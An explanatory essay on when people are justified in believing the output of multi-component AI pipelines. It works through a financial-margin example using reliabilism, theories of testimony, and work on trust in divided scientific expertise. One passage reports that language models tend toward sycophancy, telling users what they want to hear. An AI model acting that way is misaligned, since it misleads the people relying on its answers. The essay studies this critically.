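# Justified reliance on unverified steps in AI pipelines

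## AI pipelines, deference and justification

An AI pipeline is a system in which several components pass results to one another to produce one output. The components may be language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text), databases, search tools or ordinary computer code. A person who asks such a system a question usually sees only the final result. Each component has used what another returned, often without any person or program having checked whether that result was correct.

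Whether a person can properly believe the final answer under those conditions is a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge and the grounds of belief. Philosophers asked a version of it long before language models existed, because people take much of what they believe about medicine, law or distant events from others whose work they cannot check. With AI pipelines, people rely on a longer chain of sources, many of which are not human.

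### A running example

Suppose an analyst at an investment firm wants to know a manufacturer's gross margin, the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of producing what it sold. Revenue this year was $200 million and the cost of sales was $120 million, so the right answer is 40 per cent. She asks an AI pipeline. A retriever (a search program) fetches the company's annual accounts, and a language model extracts the revenue and cost of sales. A code tool computes the margin, a second model writes a short report using it, and a third model reviews the report. The analyst reads the result and recommends buying or selling.

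There are five points at which one party works from another's result without checking it:

| Who receives | What arrives | What goes unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting model | A document from the retriever | Whether it is this company's accounts for this year |
| Code tool | Revenue and cost of sales | Whether each figure comes from the right line and column |
| Writing model | The margin | The figures behind it |
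| Reviewing model | The draft, with the extracted figures and the calculation | The accounts from which the figures came |
| Analyst | The reviewed report | Everything above, and the quality of the review |

A component "accepts" a result if it uses the result as given. The term does not imply that the component believes the result, or that it has beliefs at all.

The firm is imaginary, but real systems are built in much the same way. *Comparing Open-Source and Commercial LLMs for Domain-Specific Analysis and Reporting* (2025) describes a chain of four agents for financial reporting. The first turns tables into written summaries, the second looks for trends in those summaries, the third writes the executive summary, and the last compares that summary with the input data. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) tested three current models in a pipeline that retrieves, extracts, calculates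 and writes to answer questions about US company filings. They scored separately whether the digits in each answer matched the source and whether the number referred to what the answer claimed.

Models often gave a number that appeared in the filing but was the wrong answer to the question. Asked how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group of investment managers held, one model answered 256. The filing lists that number as the holding of a single firm in the group, while the whole group held 2,854,645. Searching the filing for "256" would not have revealed the error. On ordinary financial statements, errors of this kind affected between 0.7 and 5.4 per cent of the claims that Zhu and colleagues could score, depending on the model. On the forms in which investment managers list their holdings, the range was 17 to 34 per cent. These rates are approximate, because an expert's review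 found that the automatic scorer erred in both directions. A question about a margin seems closer to the easier case of ordinary financial statements, but it can go wrong in the same way if the extracting model accurately copies a cost figure from the wrong column.

### Deference, verification, use and delegation

Deference means accepting a result because of its source, without working it out or checking it oneself. The analyst defers when she believes the margin is 40 per cent because the pipeline returned that number. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) uses the term in much this way, for professionals who treat generated claims and summaries as inputs into their own reasoning. Deference varies in strength. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) contrasts letting an output replace the user's existing reasons with adding it to them. If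 the analyst recalls that the price of steel jumped last year, she drops that thought if the output replaces her reasons, and weighs it against the report if the output is added to them. Both count as deference, because she has not worked out the margin herself.

Independent verification means checking a result without relying on the source that produced it. The analyst verifies the margin if she opens the accounts, finds the two lines and does the division. The reviewing model in the example does a weaker check, comparing the draft with figures from the same chain. It can therefore catch a slip in the writing but not a figure that was wrong from the start.

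*FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference. The researchers took passages from company filings, replaced one figure in each with a plausible wrong one, and had a small language model answer questions from the altered text. Checking only whether the answer's figure appeared in the text the model had read caught 35 per cent of the errors, while checking against the original passage caught 77 per cent. The second check relied on having the correct passage, which a working system cannot count on, so the researchers treat its result as an upper bound.

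Using a tool need not involve deference. Whether the analyst defers depends on how she treats the result, whatever kind of tool produced it. If she lets the retriever find the accounts and then reads them herself, she saves time but doesn't rely on it for any of the figures. She does still trust it to have found the right document, unless she checks the cover page. If she types 80 divided by 200 into a calculator and believes the display, she defers to the calculator, even though doing so is routine.

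*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as a series of decisions about allocating work that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. The analyst's firm delegates an action if it lets the pipeline place the trade. Delegation does not require deference, because whoever hands over the work can still check the result. Deference can also occur without delegation, as when a reader believes a figure in a report that somebody else commissioned.

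### Justification, truth and knowledge

Justification makes it epistemically proper to accept a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Suppose the pipeline in the example has an excellent record on accounts like these, and the analyst knows it. This time, the extracting model takes the cost of sales, $108 million, from last year's column and pairs it with this year's revenue. The code tool calculates correctly from these figures and returns 46 per cent. The analyst's belief is false, but according to most theories of justification it is still justified, because she relied on a source she had good reason to trust. A colleague who merely guesses the correct figure, 40 per cent, has a true belief without justification.

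A belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. Philosophers long took knowledge to be justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reliabilist Epistemology*, 2008). The pipeline can produce such a counterexample. Suppose the retriever fetches last year's accounts by mistake, which show revenue of $180 million and a cost of sales of $108 million. The margin comes out at 40 per cent, which happens to be this year's figure as well. The analyst's belief about this year's margin is true and justified, yet few would say that she knows the margin, because she is right by luck.

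### Where justification comes from

Internalists hold that only factors internal to a person determine whether her beliefs are justified, and externalists deny this (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology*). "Internal" usually means either what she can discover by reflection or, more broadly, anything in her mental life.

One version of the example favours the internalist. Two analysts at different firms read identical reports on the same morning, with the same past experience of their pipelines and the same reasons for trusting them. Overnight, a supplier changed the retriever at one of the firms, and it now often fetches material from the wrong year. Neither analyst has had any sign of this. It seems harsh to call only one of them justified when both have the same evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist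 Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes an externalist reply, on which the unlucky analyst is blameless and has an excuse for her belief, but the belief still falls short of the standard for justification.

Another version favours the externalist. An analyst tested the pipeline thoroughly two years ago and found it sound, but she has since forgotten the tests and could not say why she trusts it. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) discusses forgotten evidence of this sort and concludes that a belief can remain justified even though the believer cannot show that it is. An internalist who ties justification to what the analyst can now recall has to say that her belief stopped being justified when she forgot the tests.

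Goldman's paper is also the classic statement of reliabilism, the best-known externalist theory. He noticed that the ways of forming beliefs that people regard as bad, such as wishful thinking and guesswork, tend to produce errors, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truths. He proposed that a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that mostly produces true beliefs. A reliable process can still produce some errors, so a justified belief can be false.

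Goldman needed a separate clause for reasoning, because even flawless reasoning can produce falsehoods from false premises. He called a process conditionally reliable if a sufficient proportion of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. A belief reached by reasoning is then justified if the reasoning is conditionally reliable and the beliefs that went into it were themselves justified, so its justification depends on its whole history. The code tool in the example is about as conditionally reliable as a process can be, but it can't correct a wrong cost figure. Goldman also considers a weaker notion that requires only the last stage to be sound, and he grants that someone who reasons well from bad premises is justified in a sense. But he adds that this sense is further from what knowledge requires.

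The theory does not apply straightforwardly to a pipeline. Goldman confines the relevant processes, with some hesitation, to events inside the believer's nervous system, and a retriever and three language models are outside the analyst's. One could widen the process to include them, or keep his restriction and ask how reliable her habit of believing these reports is, which also depends on the pipeline. It is also unclear which process to assess, since a pipeline may do well on manufacturers and badly on banks, and Goldman concedes that he has no precise rule for how broadly or narrowly to describe a process.

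The standard objection to reliabilism is Laurence BonJour's 1980 case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against having it. The power gives Norman a true belief about where the President is, and BonJour judges that belief unjustified. A new employee who believes an unsigned report from a pipeline she has never heard of is in a similar position, however reliable the pipeline is. Some reliabilists accept that such beliefs are justified. Others require something of the believer in addition to reliability, but their view is still externalist because justification still depends partly on outside facts. The analyst who knows her pipeline's record would meet both requirements, as long as the pipeline is still as reliable as its record indicates.

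### Three questions about the report

The main question below is whether the analyst is justified in believing that the margin is 40 per cent. She is a person and plainly has beliefs. The possible justifications for this one, as just described, are her reasons for trusting the pipeline and the pipeline's actual reliability.

A separate question is whether the pipeline itself has justified beliefs. This presupposes that it has beliefs at all, which is disputed. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that generative systems lack the machinery for maintaining beliefs and have no internal place where a claim could be tested, withdrawn or defended. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note the dispute but set it aside because, they argue, what matters for ethics and safety is how such systems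 affect people and one another. Citing Goldman, they suggest in a footnote that a system can yield "justified outputs" if it tracks the truth reliably enough. This goes beyond Goldman's paper, which is about beliefs throughout.

We can assess whether the analyst's reliance is justified without settling whether the AI system has beliefs. People form justified beliefs about the temperature by reading thermometers, though thermometers have no beliefs. Karnatak and colleagues likewise ask when a user's reliance is warranted, without assuming that the system knows or understands anything. Lange goes further and argues that, since some AI systems already seem to serve as epistemic authorities, one should reject theories on which an authority must have beliefs. Whether the system has beliefs may still affect the kind of justification available, because some philosophers think that testimony, accepting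 a claim on another's word, requires a speaker who can vouch for the claim.

Whether the firm may properly act on the report depends on the stakes as well as the evidence. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish tasks by how critical they are and by whether their effects can be undone. A financial trade, for example, is harder to reverse than a draft email. The analyst might be justified in believing the margin even though the firm would be wrong to stake a large sum on it without checking it again. Conversely, the firm could reasonably delay a purchase because of a report that nobody there quite believes.

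### The puzzle

The analyst uses the pipeline because she does not have time to do the work herself. Rajpurohit and colleagues point out that a single quarterly report can run to 60 or 100 pages. To verify the cost figure, she has to find the right filing, table and column, which is most of the work she wanted the pipeline to do. Firms face the same problem. Tomašev and colleagues observe that for high-consequence tasks, rigorous monitoring can cost so much that a human is the cheaper choice. If the analyst adds another model to do the checking, she has to accept that model's result without verifying it too.

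If she leaves the steps unchecked, though, an error near the start can reach her recommendation. If the extracting model reads the wrong column, the code tool still divides correctly, the writing model copies 46 per cent accurately, and the reviewing model finds that the report matches the figures it received. Four of the five components have worked as designed, but the analyst recommends a company whose margin is six points lower than she believes.

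Something close to this happened when Rajpurohit and colleagues asked their own system how the revenue and margins of the chipmaker NVIDIA had changed in the last quarter. The system was an unfinished prototype, and the researchers knew that one component still read from a sample file. That file held figures for a rival, AMD. The system correctly computed the changes in AMD's revenue but presented them as NVIDIA's. Its validator, code that compares the numbers in a draft with the computed ones, passed the answer at the first attempt. The accompanying chart was labelled "SAMPLE DATA", but nothing in the written answer revealed the mistake.

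## Theories of testimony and whether they cover machines

Testimony is a claim offered for others to accept on the speaker's word, such as a stranger's directions or a company's published accounts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), Jonathan Adler explains why relying on testimony is puzzling. Speakers lie, make mistakes and express themselves badly, and a hearer can seldom check what they say during a conversation, so a speaker's bare word seems a weak basis for belief. Yet people rely on it for much of what they believe. An analyst who believes a pipeline's report is in the same position if a pipeline can testify, but otherwise she needs some other account of why she may believe it.

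### Reasons for trusting a speaker

Reductionists hold that testimony gives no justification of its own and that a hearer needs positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable. The hearer perceives that somebody made a claim, remembers how such claims have turned out before, and infers that this one is probably true. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces the view to David Hume and gives it two conditions. The hearer must have reasons for trusting the testimony that do not ultimately rest on more testimony, and she must have no undefeated defeater. A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens her justification, such as news that the speaker bears a grudge, and it is undefeated if nothing else she knows cancels it.

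Global reductionists want reasons for trusting testimony in general. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody could collect them. I may have to ask Bill whether Alice usually tells the truth, and then ask Carly about Bill, so the inquiry either goes in a circle or never ends. Nobody has time to confirm a fair sample of what people say about history, medicine and biology, either. Elizabeth Fricker added that testimony is too mixed a category to have one level of reliability, since people report their own taste in music far more reliably than they report on politics. Her point also applies to pipelines. The models that Zhu and colleagues tested did far worse on investment managers' holdings than on ordinary financial statements, so an analyst would learn very little from a single reliability figure for "AI output".

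Fricker's own view is local reductionism, which says a hearer needs reasons for trusting this speaker, on this topic, on this occasion. I have such reasons if a friend has told me about new pets before and each time I visited and saw the animal. Critics reply that this standard is too high. Three-year-olds learn from their parents without having checked their record. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer, though she knows almost nothing about the stranger or how honest local people are. Some philosophers also cite social psychology experiments that suggest people are poor at spotting false testimony. Fricker exempts young children from the requirement, and others reply that the traveller can infer a good deal from the setting.

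These objections are much weaker when the "speaker" is office software. The analyst is an adult who will use the same system hundreds of times, and she can test it on cases where she already knows the answer, which hardly anyone can do with a stranger.

### A default right to believe

Non-reductionists think a hearer has a presumptive right to believe what people tell her. She needs no positive reasons to trust them, and loses the right only if she has an undefeated reason for doubt. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, compared testimony with perception. People may trust their eyes without first proving them reliable, and Reid thought that nature, or God, had also disposed them to tell the truth and to believe others, and had given them some sense of when to doubt. Modern defenders include Coady and Tyler Burge.

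The usual complaint against non-reductionism is that it licenses gullibility. Fricker's example is an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. Jennifer Lackey imagines that aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no evidence against the report and no reason to trust it, and believing it seems irrational. Some non-reductionists reply that the hearer must also stay alert for defeaters, but the finder could do that and still have no evidence about whether the report is true.

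Adler suggests that hearers in ordinary conversation are never really in that position, because they know so much about how conversation works. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists the evidence they share. Most testimony is true, and people notice when it isn't, because they act on it. People who mislead others lose their reputation. Upbringing teaches honesty, and lying is usually more trouble than it is worth. Speakers know that hearers screen out claims that conflict with what they already know, such as a report of a July snowstorm in Miami Beach, so they rarely make such claims.

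Little of this evidence transfers to a language model. A supplier has a reputation to lose, but the model had no moral upbringing and faces no embarrassment. Screening for plausibility still helps, but it works less well because a program that has learned to produce likely text will tend to produce plausible errors. For example, a gross margin of 46 per cent is no more surprising for a manufacturer than one of 40. That leaves the first item on Adler's list, the record of how often the output has been true, which is the sort of evidence reductionists wanted all along.

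### Burge's argument from intelligibility

Burge offered a deeper reason for the default in "Content Preservation" (1993). He concluded that a person is entitled to accept something that is presented to her as true and that she can understand, unless she has stronger reasons not to. He called this the Acceptance Principle. If his argument succeeds, a hearer may trust an intelligible message without any evidence about how often messages of that kind are true. An entitlement, in Burge's sense, makes a belief proper even if the believer cannot state any reasons for it.

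*Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2016) reconstructs the argument from Burge's papers. The first premise is that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source. Burge thinks a sentence with content must come from a system that interacts with the world and uses reasons to form beliefs and intentions. The second premise is that a rational source is a guide to truth, other things being equal. A rational being perceives, remembers and reasons, which in normal conditions gives it mostly true beliefs, and it does not make assertions on matters where it lacks competence. The conclusion is that an intelligible message is a sign of truth, though further evidence can override this.

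Lying is a problem for the second premise, because a perfectly rational person may lie when it serves her interests. Burge answers that reason has a "transpersonal" function, which is to present the truth regardless of anyone's private interests. A liar may act rationally on balance, but she goes against that function. So a hearer may presume that a rational speaker is sincere unless there is some sign that special interests are involved.

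Burge originally went further and held that perception plays no part in justifying some beliefs acquired from testimony. Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, objected that if Mary tells Ben there is a stop sign on the corner, and Ben then gets evidence that he hallucinated her voice, he loses his justification, so hearing her must have been part of it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, Burge came to regard this stronger thesis as a large mistake, though for a reason that none of his critics had identified. But Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, notes that Burge kept both the Acceptance Principle and the claim that it has its basis in reason, so the argument from intelligibility must still be judged on its own premises.

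### The premises applied to a language model

A language model learns mostly from text that people wrote, and developers then train it further to give answers that users or automatic tests rate highly. Its sentences are certainly intelligible, but that doesn't settle whether they come from a rational source. The people who wrote the training text were rational, but none of them claimed that this manufacturer's margin was 46 per cent. Their writing explains why the sentence is in good English, but gives no reason to believe it. The only other candidate for a rational source is the model itself, and philosophers disagree about whether any current model has beliefs or intentions. Burge's argument doesn't exclude machines as such. Graham remarks that it would cover a Martian or an intelligent blob, provided either was rational.

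Burge could reply that a sign can be good even if it sometimes misleads. In Graham's reconstruction, the entitlement requires reliability only in normal conditions, roughly those in which people acquired their ability to understand speech, and in those conditions speech came from people. Hearers keep the entitlement in abnormal conditions as long as they have no reason to suspect that conditions are abnormal. Oddly, then, a reader who mistakes a model's report for a colleague's work is still entitled to believe it. The analyst knows that a pipeline wrote her report, so she has such a reason and can't rely on the presumption. I suspect that few readers can now claim for long to have no such reason, since so much text in offices comes from models.

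The second premise is no stronger, even if the model is rational in some sense. A competent human speaker usually stops or hedges when she runs out of knowledge, but training for fluency doesn't teach a model to do this. The wrong shareholding that Zhu and colleagues recorded for Point72 is as intelligible as the right one. Sincerity seems less of a problem, since a model has no obvious private interest in deceiving anyone, but models also tend to tell users what they want to hear. This tendency, called sycophancy, can make an answer less accurate without anyone having lied.

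Many developers try to train models to answer truthfully. The link between intelligibility and truth then depends on how well the training worked, which only testing can show. Graham raises a related objection to Burge's account of human speakers, that having a function does not guarantee performing it reliably. A rabbit's danger detector may go off mostly when there is no danger and still keep the rabbit alive. Similarly, a model whose function is to give true answers might give them often enough to be worth paying for but not often enough to justify believing it.

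He also points out that people learned much of what they tell one another at least partly through perception. Testimony can therefore be no more secure than perception, and Burge himself no longer holds that perception must be reliable by its nature. In the running example, the retriever plays the part of perception, and the same limit applies to every component after it.

### Transmission and generation

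Philosophers also disagree about how testimony gives a hearer knowledge. On a transmission view, testimony passes on knowledge that the speaker already has, much as memory keeps knowledge that a person acquired earlier. On a generation view, a hearer can learn something from a speaker who doesn't know it. Greco (2015), in *What is Transmission?*, explains the idea behind the transmission view by saying that nobody can transmit what she does not have. Lackey, who rejects this view, states its principle for justification as well as knowledge, so that a hearer's belief is justified through a speaker's testimony only if the speaker's own belief is justified.

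Greco defends a more modest version. He thinks that transmission happens only in some exchanges, where it relieves the hearer of work she would otherwise have to do. If an accountant tells his client that the tax rules have changed, she can take his word for it. If a used-car salesman tells a customer that a car has never been in an accident, she has to check for herself, even if he is honest and knows it to be true. An analyst with a new pipeline seems closer to the customer, at least until she has learned something about how it performs.

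Lackey's best-known case against the transmission view concerns a schoolteacher called Stella, a devout Christian who believes on faith that evolutionary theory is false. Stella recognises that the scientific evidence is against her and thinks a teacher ought to present what the evidence supports. So she consults reliable books and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her. Lackey judges that they now know it, although Stella does not, because she doesn't believe it. Lackey concludes that testimonial knowledge depends on whether the speaker's statements are reliable, and Stella's are, even though her beliefs on the subject are not.

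If that is right, people can learn from a component that has no beliefs. The extracting model need not believe that the cost of sales was $120 million, but it has to return that figure because that is what the accounts show. Lackey's case does not show that any particular machine is reliable, however. Stella's lessons can be trusted because she understands the evidence and has decided to follow it. A component without beliefs has made no such decision, so its reliability needs a different explanation, in its design, its training or its test results.

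A defender of transmission can reply that Stella is only a conduit. Biologists who know that humans evolved from *Homo erectus* wrote the books, and their knowledge reaches the children through her. This reply fits a pipeline rather well, since the manufacturer's accountants know the revenue and the cost of sales, and one can think of the components as passing that knowledge to the analyst. It fits the margin less well if the accounts list the two figures but not the percentage, because the code tool has then produced something that was not there to pass on. The transmission theorist has to treat the division as reasoning carried out on the analyst's behalf, and explain how reasoning that nobody did can justify her belief in the result.

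The view has harsher consequences when the first step in the chain has no grounds. Suppose the extracting model cannot read the table and fills the gap with a likely number, which happens to be $120 million. The code tool divides correctly, and the writing and reviewing models pass the result along without error. On a pure transmission view, the extracting model has no grounds to pass on, so no later recipient gets any, however long the chain is and however well each later step works. The analyst may still have grounds of her own, such as the pipeline's good record, and these might justify her belief that the margin is 40 per cent. But she would not know it, because she would be right by luck. A generation theorist can add that a later component could supply the missing grounds by checking the accounts, though none does so in the running example.

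### Whether machine output is testimony

Most philosophers of testimony think that only people can testify. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, finds three assumptions behind this view. A testifier must intend to convey something, others must be able to hold her responsible for what she says, and it must make sense to trust her, not merely rely on her. Fricker classes automated railway station announcements as fake testimony on the first ground, because they sound like someone making a statement when nobody is. She also holds that a speaker is responsible for the truth of what she asserts. A 2025 forum post, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, similarly argues that people reading one another's words care mainly about the thinking behind them, and that a language model's text has no such thinking behind it.

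Responsibility has some bearing on justification, since a person who must answer for an error has a reason to take care. With a pipeline, any responsibility lies with the supplier and the firm. Research teams already face the problem of how far trust can rest on people at that distance. Intention seems to matter less to the analyst. If the figure is right, and the process that produced it gets such figures right, it is hard to see what she lacks just because nobody meant to tell her.

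As Freiman reports, Christopher Green argues that a belief formed from a machine's statement can have the same content and the same standing as one formed from a person's, and that the hearer uses the same abilities and has the same experience in both cases. Green concludes that machine statements do not need a separate category. Freiman answers that this would mean treating machines as having intentions and as appropriate objects of trust, which conflicts with accepted views in the field. That objection succeeds only if the accepted views are correct, and Green's position amounts to denying that they are. Freiman is more persuasive against the suggestion that a model's output is the group testimony of everyone whose writing went into its training. Those people never meant to testify on the matter in question, and treating them as the speakers would draw attention away from the engineers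 and companies that built the system.

An alternative is to treat the pipeline as an instrument. In Freiman's account, Ernest Sosa thinks instruments and testimony differ less than they seem to, because language is itself an instrument for learning what other people think. He holds that people may trust their senses by default because evolution supplied them, but need a rational basis for trusting an instrument, which repeated successful use can provide. On this view, relying on testimony already means relying on an instrument, so an analyst who called the pipeline a speaker would still need evidence for trusting it.

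Christensen and Kornblith reach a similar point by comparing two ways of learning the time. Ben can hear from Mary that it is three o'clock, or he can look at a clock. Either way, he perceives a symbol that stands for the time by convention, and he forms the belief without consciously inferring that Mary or clocks are reliable. They were criticizing Burge's claim about perception and were not writing about talking machines, but their comparison suggests that much of the dispute over the word "testimony" could be settled either way without changing what Ben needs for his belief to be justified.

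Freiman thinks the instrument model leaves something out. Philosophers who write about instruments ask whether a fuel gauge works and whether the driver can see it, but they say little about statements in ordinary language. The difference is real, although it does not seem to me fatal to the instrument model. A fuel gauge reports one quantity, so one record of its accuracy is enough. A language model can make statements about anything, and its record on margins is little evidence of its accuracy on shareholdings. A user who treats it as an instrument therefore has to treat it as very many instruments, each with its own record of accuracy.

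Freiman proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for beliefs that people form from a non-human source's statements in natural language. The analyst's belief about the margin fits this category, but she can't use the category to judge whether her belief is justified, because Freiman gives no conditions for justification.

In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis in philosophy, Bell (2026) makes this complaint about new categories in general. Bell suggests that philosophers do without them and reason about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, while remembering that it is not one. Bell bases this method on Mary Hesse's account of analogies in science. A conclusion about people carries over to machines if the two share the features that support it in the human case, and if no known difference between them undermines that support. Suppose the analyst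 must choose between two pipelines that give different margins. A layperson choosing between two human experts would look at their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree with them. Bell argues that the same criteria apply to the pipelines, because they bear on how likely a source is to be right and do not depend on its having a mind.

Track record carries over from people to machines. Agreement between sources is more doubtful, because two models that learned from much the same text may make the same mistakes, a possibility that Bell's list of differences between people and machines omits. The method of adapting rules about people to machines does allow for correction. Bell considers a rule, adapted from work on deference to experts, that would permit deferring to an opaque system whenever no person or transparent program has done the task before. This rule would excuse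 users from checks that take only a moment, so one has to return to the human case and look for the missing condition.

Bell also concedes that the approach is not made for "hard" questions, such as what a language model must be like for its outputs to justify belief. The answer depends on factors with no close human counterpart, such as how developers trained the model and whether it retrieves documents before answering. This is a large concession for anyone who relies on a pipeline, because the analogy can help the analyst decide which system to prefer, but she needs evidence about the systems themselves to decide whether to believe either of them.

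### What the analyst needs

A local reductionist would want the analyst to have reasons for trusting this pipeline on manufacturers' margins. The supplier's claims and a colleague's recommendation are not enough by themselves, since both are testimony. She could check the figures in thirty earlier reports against the companies' accounts. The accounts are also testimony, but that does not matter here, because she is testing only whether the pipeline reports them correctly. To believe the margin itself, she must also trust the manufacturer's figures. A strict demand for reasons that do not rest on testimony is then very hard to meet, because almost everything she knows about auditors and the penalties for false accounts comes from other people.

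On the non-reductionist view, the analyst may accept the accounts unless she has a reason not to, because they come from people. If Burge's premises fail for language models, as I think they do, this default covers what the manufacturer said but not the pipeline's version of it. Someone who extended it to the pipeline would have to say that the analyst is justified in relying on an unknown system on her first morning with it, as long as nothing looks wrong, which is very close to believing the aliens' notebook.

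A transmission theorist looks instead at the chain that produced the report, and requires that somebody knew the figures and that every step preserved them. When the extracting model pairs last year's cost with this year's revenue, the manufacturer's accountants knew both numbers, but the resulting margin of 46 per cent is false, so nobody ever knew it. The analyst cannot tell from the finished report whether the chain meets these conditions, so she could meet every requirement on her own conduct and still not satisfy the transmission theorist.

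On Lackey's positive view, the hearer needs enough reason to make her trust rational, which can be less than Fricker requires, and the source must be reliable. Applied to machines, this view supports the analyst's trust on an ordinary day, when she has checked a fair number of reports and the pipeline still works as it did when she checked them. Her counterpart at the other firm, whose supplier changed the retriever overnight, has the same reasons as before, but on this view her belief is no longer justified.

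## Divided expertise, trust and accountability

Scientists relied on work they could not check long before AI pipelines existed. In the early 1980s, a physics paper on charmed particles, which are short-lived subatomic particles, had 99 authors. No one person could have done the experiment, because it required several specialities and more years of work than anyone has. Many of the authors could not have explained how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig (1985) used this case in *Epistemic Dependence* to ask who, if anyone, knew the result.

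### Who knows what nobody can check

Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding, but he says he has no evidence for either. He could gather evidence for a few such beliefs, but he wouldn't live long enough to do it for all of them. The physics paper shows that experts often lack some of the evidence themselves and depend on one another for it, much as laypeople depend on experts.

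If a person must hold all the evidence for a result in order to know it, none of the 99 physicists knew their result. Yet it would be strange to say that a careful and successful experiment produced no knowledge. Hardwig argued that either the group knew the result although no member did, or a member could know it on grounds that other people held. In the second case, a physicist relies on having good reason to think her colleagues have good reasons. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes this as replacing part of the justification with trust. She quotes a 1991 paper in which Hardwig calls the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

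Physicists teach such results and plan new experiments around them, which would be odd if only the group knew them. The idea that only the group knows also requires groups to have beliefs of their own, and philosophers disagree about whether they do. Even if they do, a member may know the results too, because she can learn them from the group as she might from a textbook. In the running example, the knower would be some combination of the manufacturer's accountants, the components and the analyst. That wouldn't help the analyst decide what she herself may believe.

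If a member can know something on other people's grounds, she seems to know it without evidence, which looks like faith. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects Hardwig's claim that the person who trusts has no evidence. If that is right, a physicist who knows her colleague is competent and has spent two years on the detector has evidence for the colleague's figure, though of a different kind from the colleague's own. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, also tries to show how a belief held on trust can be justified and amount to knowledge.

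Hardwig's second option is easier to accept on these terms if the evidence about colleagues is good. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, proposes that people who cannot assess a claim themselves should consistently assess how reliable its source is, and that they have a duty to do so in their own field of competence. Company accounts are the analyst's field, so under this standard she must do more than a client who reads her recommendation.

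### Opaque and translucent dependence

The philosopher Susann Wagenknecht calls dependence on a colleague opaque when someone lacks the skill to check the colleague's work at all, and translucent when they know enough to check part of it. For example, a biologist's dependence on a statistician's analysis is translucent if she can tell whether it covers the right samples and whether the answer is plausible, even if she cannot follow the method.

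The links in the running example fall at different points on this scale:

| Who depends on what | What the receiver could check | Kind of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting model on the retriever | The company and year on the cover, but not whether a corrected version exists elsewhere | Translucent |
| Code tool on the extracting model | Only that it has received two numbers | Opaque |
| Writing model on the code tool | Whether the margin is plausible, but not the division, because it does not receive the figures | Translucent |
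| Reviewing model on the draft | The division and the wording, but not the figures, because it does not receive the accounts | Translucent |
| Analyst on the report | Every figure, if she opens the accounts, but not how the models produced them | Translucent |

Wagenknecht's distinction concerns skill, but two of the components in the table lack material. The reviewing model may be able to read a set of accounts, but nobody has sent it any. This is much easier to fix than a human colleague's lack of training. Supplying the material also makes a large difference, as Rajpurohit and colleagues found when they checked answers against the original passages.

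Given time, the analyst can check the result completely, but neither she nor anyone else can check the process inside the models. Her ability to check the result may not last. Hila warns that people who hand over their reasoning to a reliable system have less incentive to understand the subject. Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue that if AI systems take over the routine work, people have to step in only for the difficult cases, without the practice that would prepare them. An analyst who hasn't opened a set of accounts for three years may find that her dependence has become opaque without anyone having decided that it should. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people work that the system could have done, to keep their skills up.

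### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen argues that dependence on AI lacks something that makes dependence on colleagues acceptable. She starts from what she calls the necessary trust view, which holds that scientists have to trust one another because they cannot double-check everything their colleagues do and often lack the skill to check it at all. She finds this view widely accepted among philosophers who study how scientists produce knowledge together.

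She uses "trust" to mean more than reliance, a distinction that goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier. Someone who trusts can be betrayed, rather than only disappointed like someone who merely relies. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) gives the example of a light bulb, which it makes sense to rely on but not to demand an apology from when it fails.

Koskinen gives several reasons why scientists need trust in this stronger sense. A colleague might invent data, work carelessly or steal an idea. Colleagues also make value judgements that others have to accept, such as how to weigh the risk of one kind of error against another. Training, peer review and good records limit these risks, so scientists do not trust blindly. But these safeguards also depend on people doing their part honestly, so scientists cannot avoid trust altogether.

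Her next premise is that only an agent who can take responsibility can be trusted in this sense, because nothing else could betray anyone. Scientific instruments are not such agents. This caused no difficulty in the past, because a scientist who did not understand an instrument could trust the people who designed and built it, just as someone who crosses a bridge trusts its engineers.

Like earlier instruments, AI applications are not responsible agents. Koskinen argues that they differ from those instruments because many are too complex and too fast for anyone, including their developers, to follow in full. Nobody can then take full and informed responsibility for how such an application works, and its users have no one to trust who has all the relevant knowledge.

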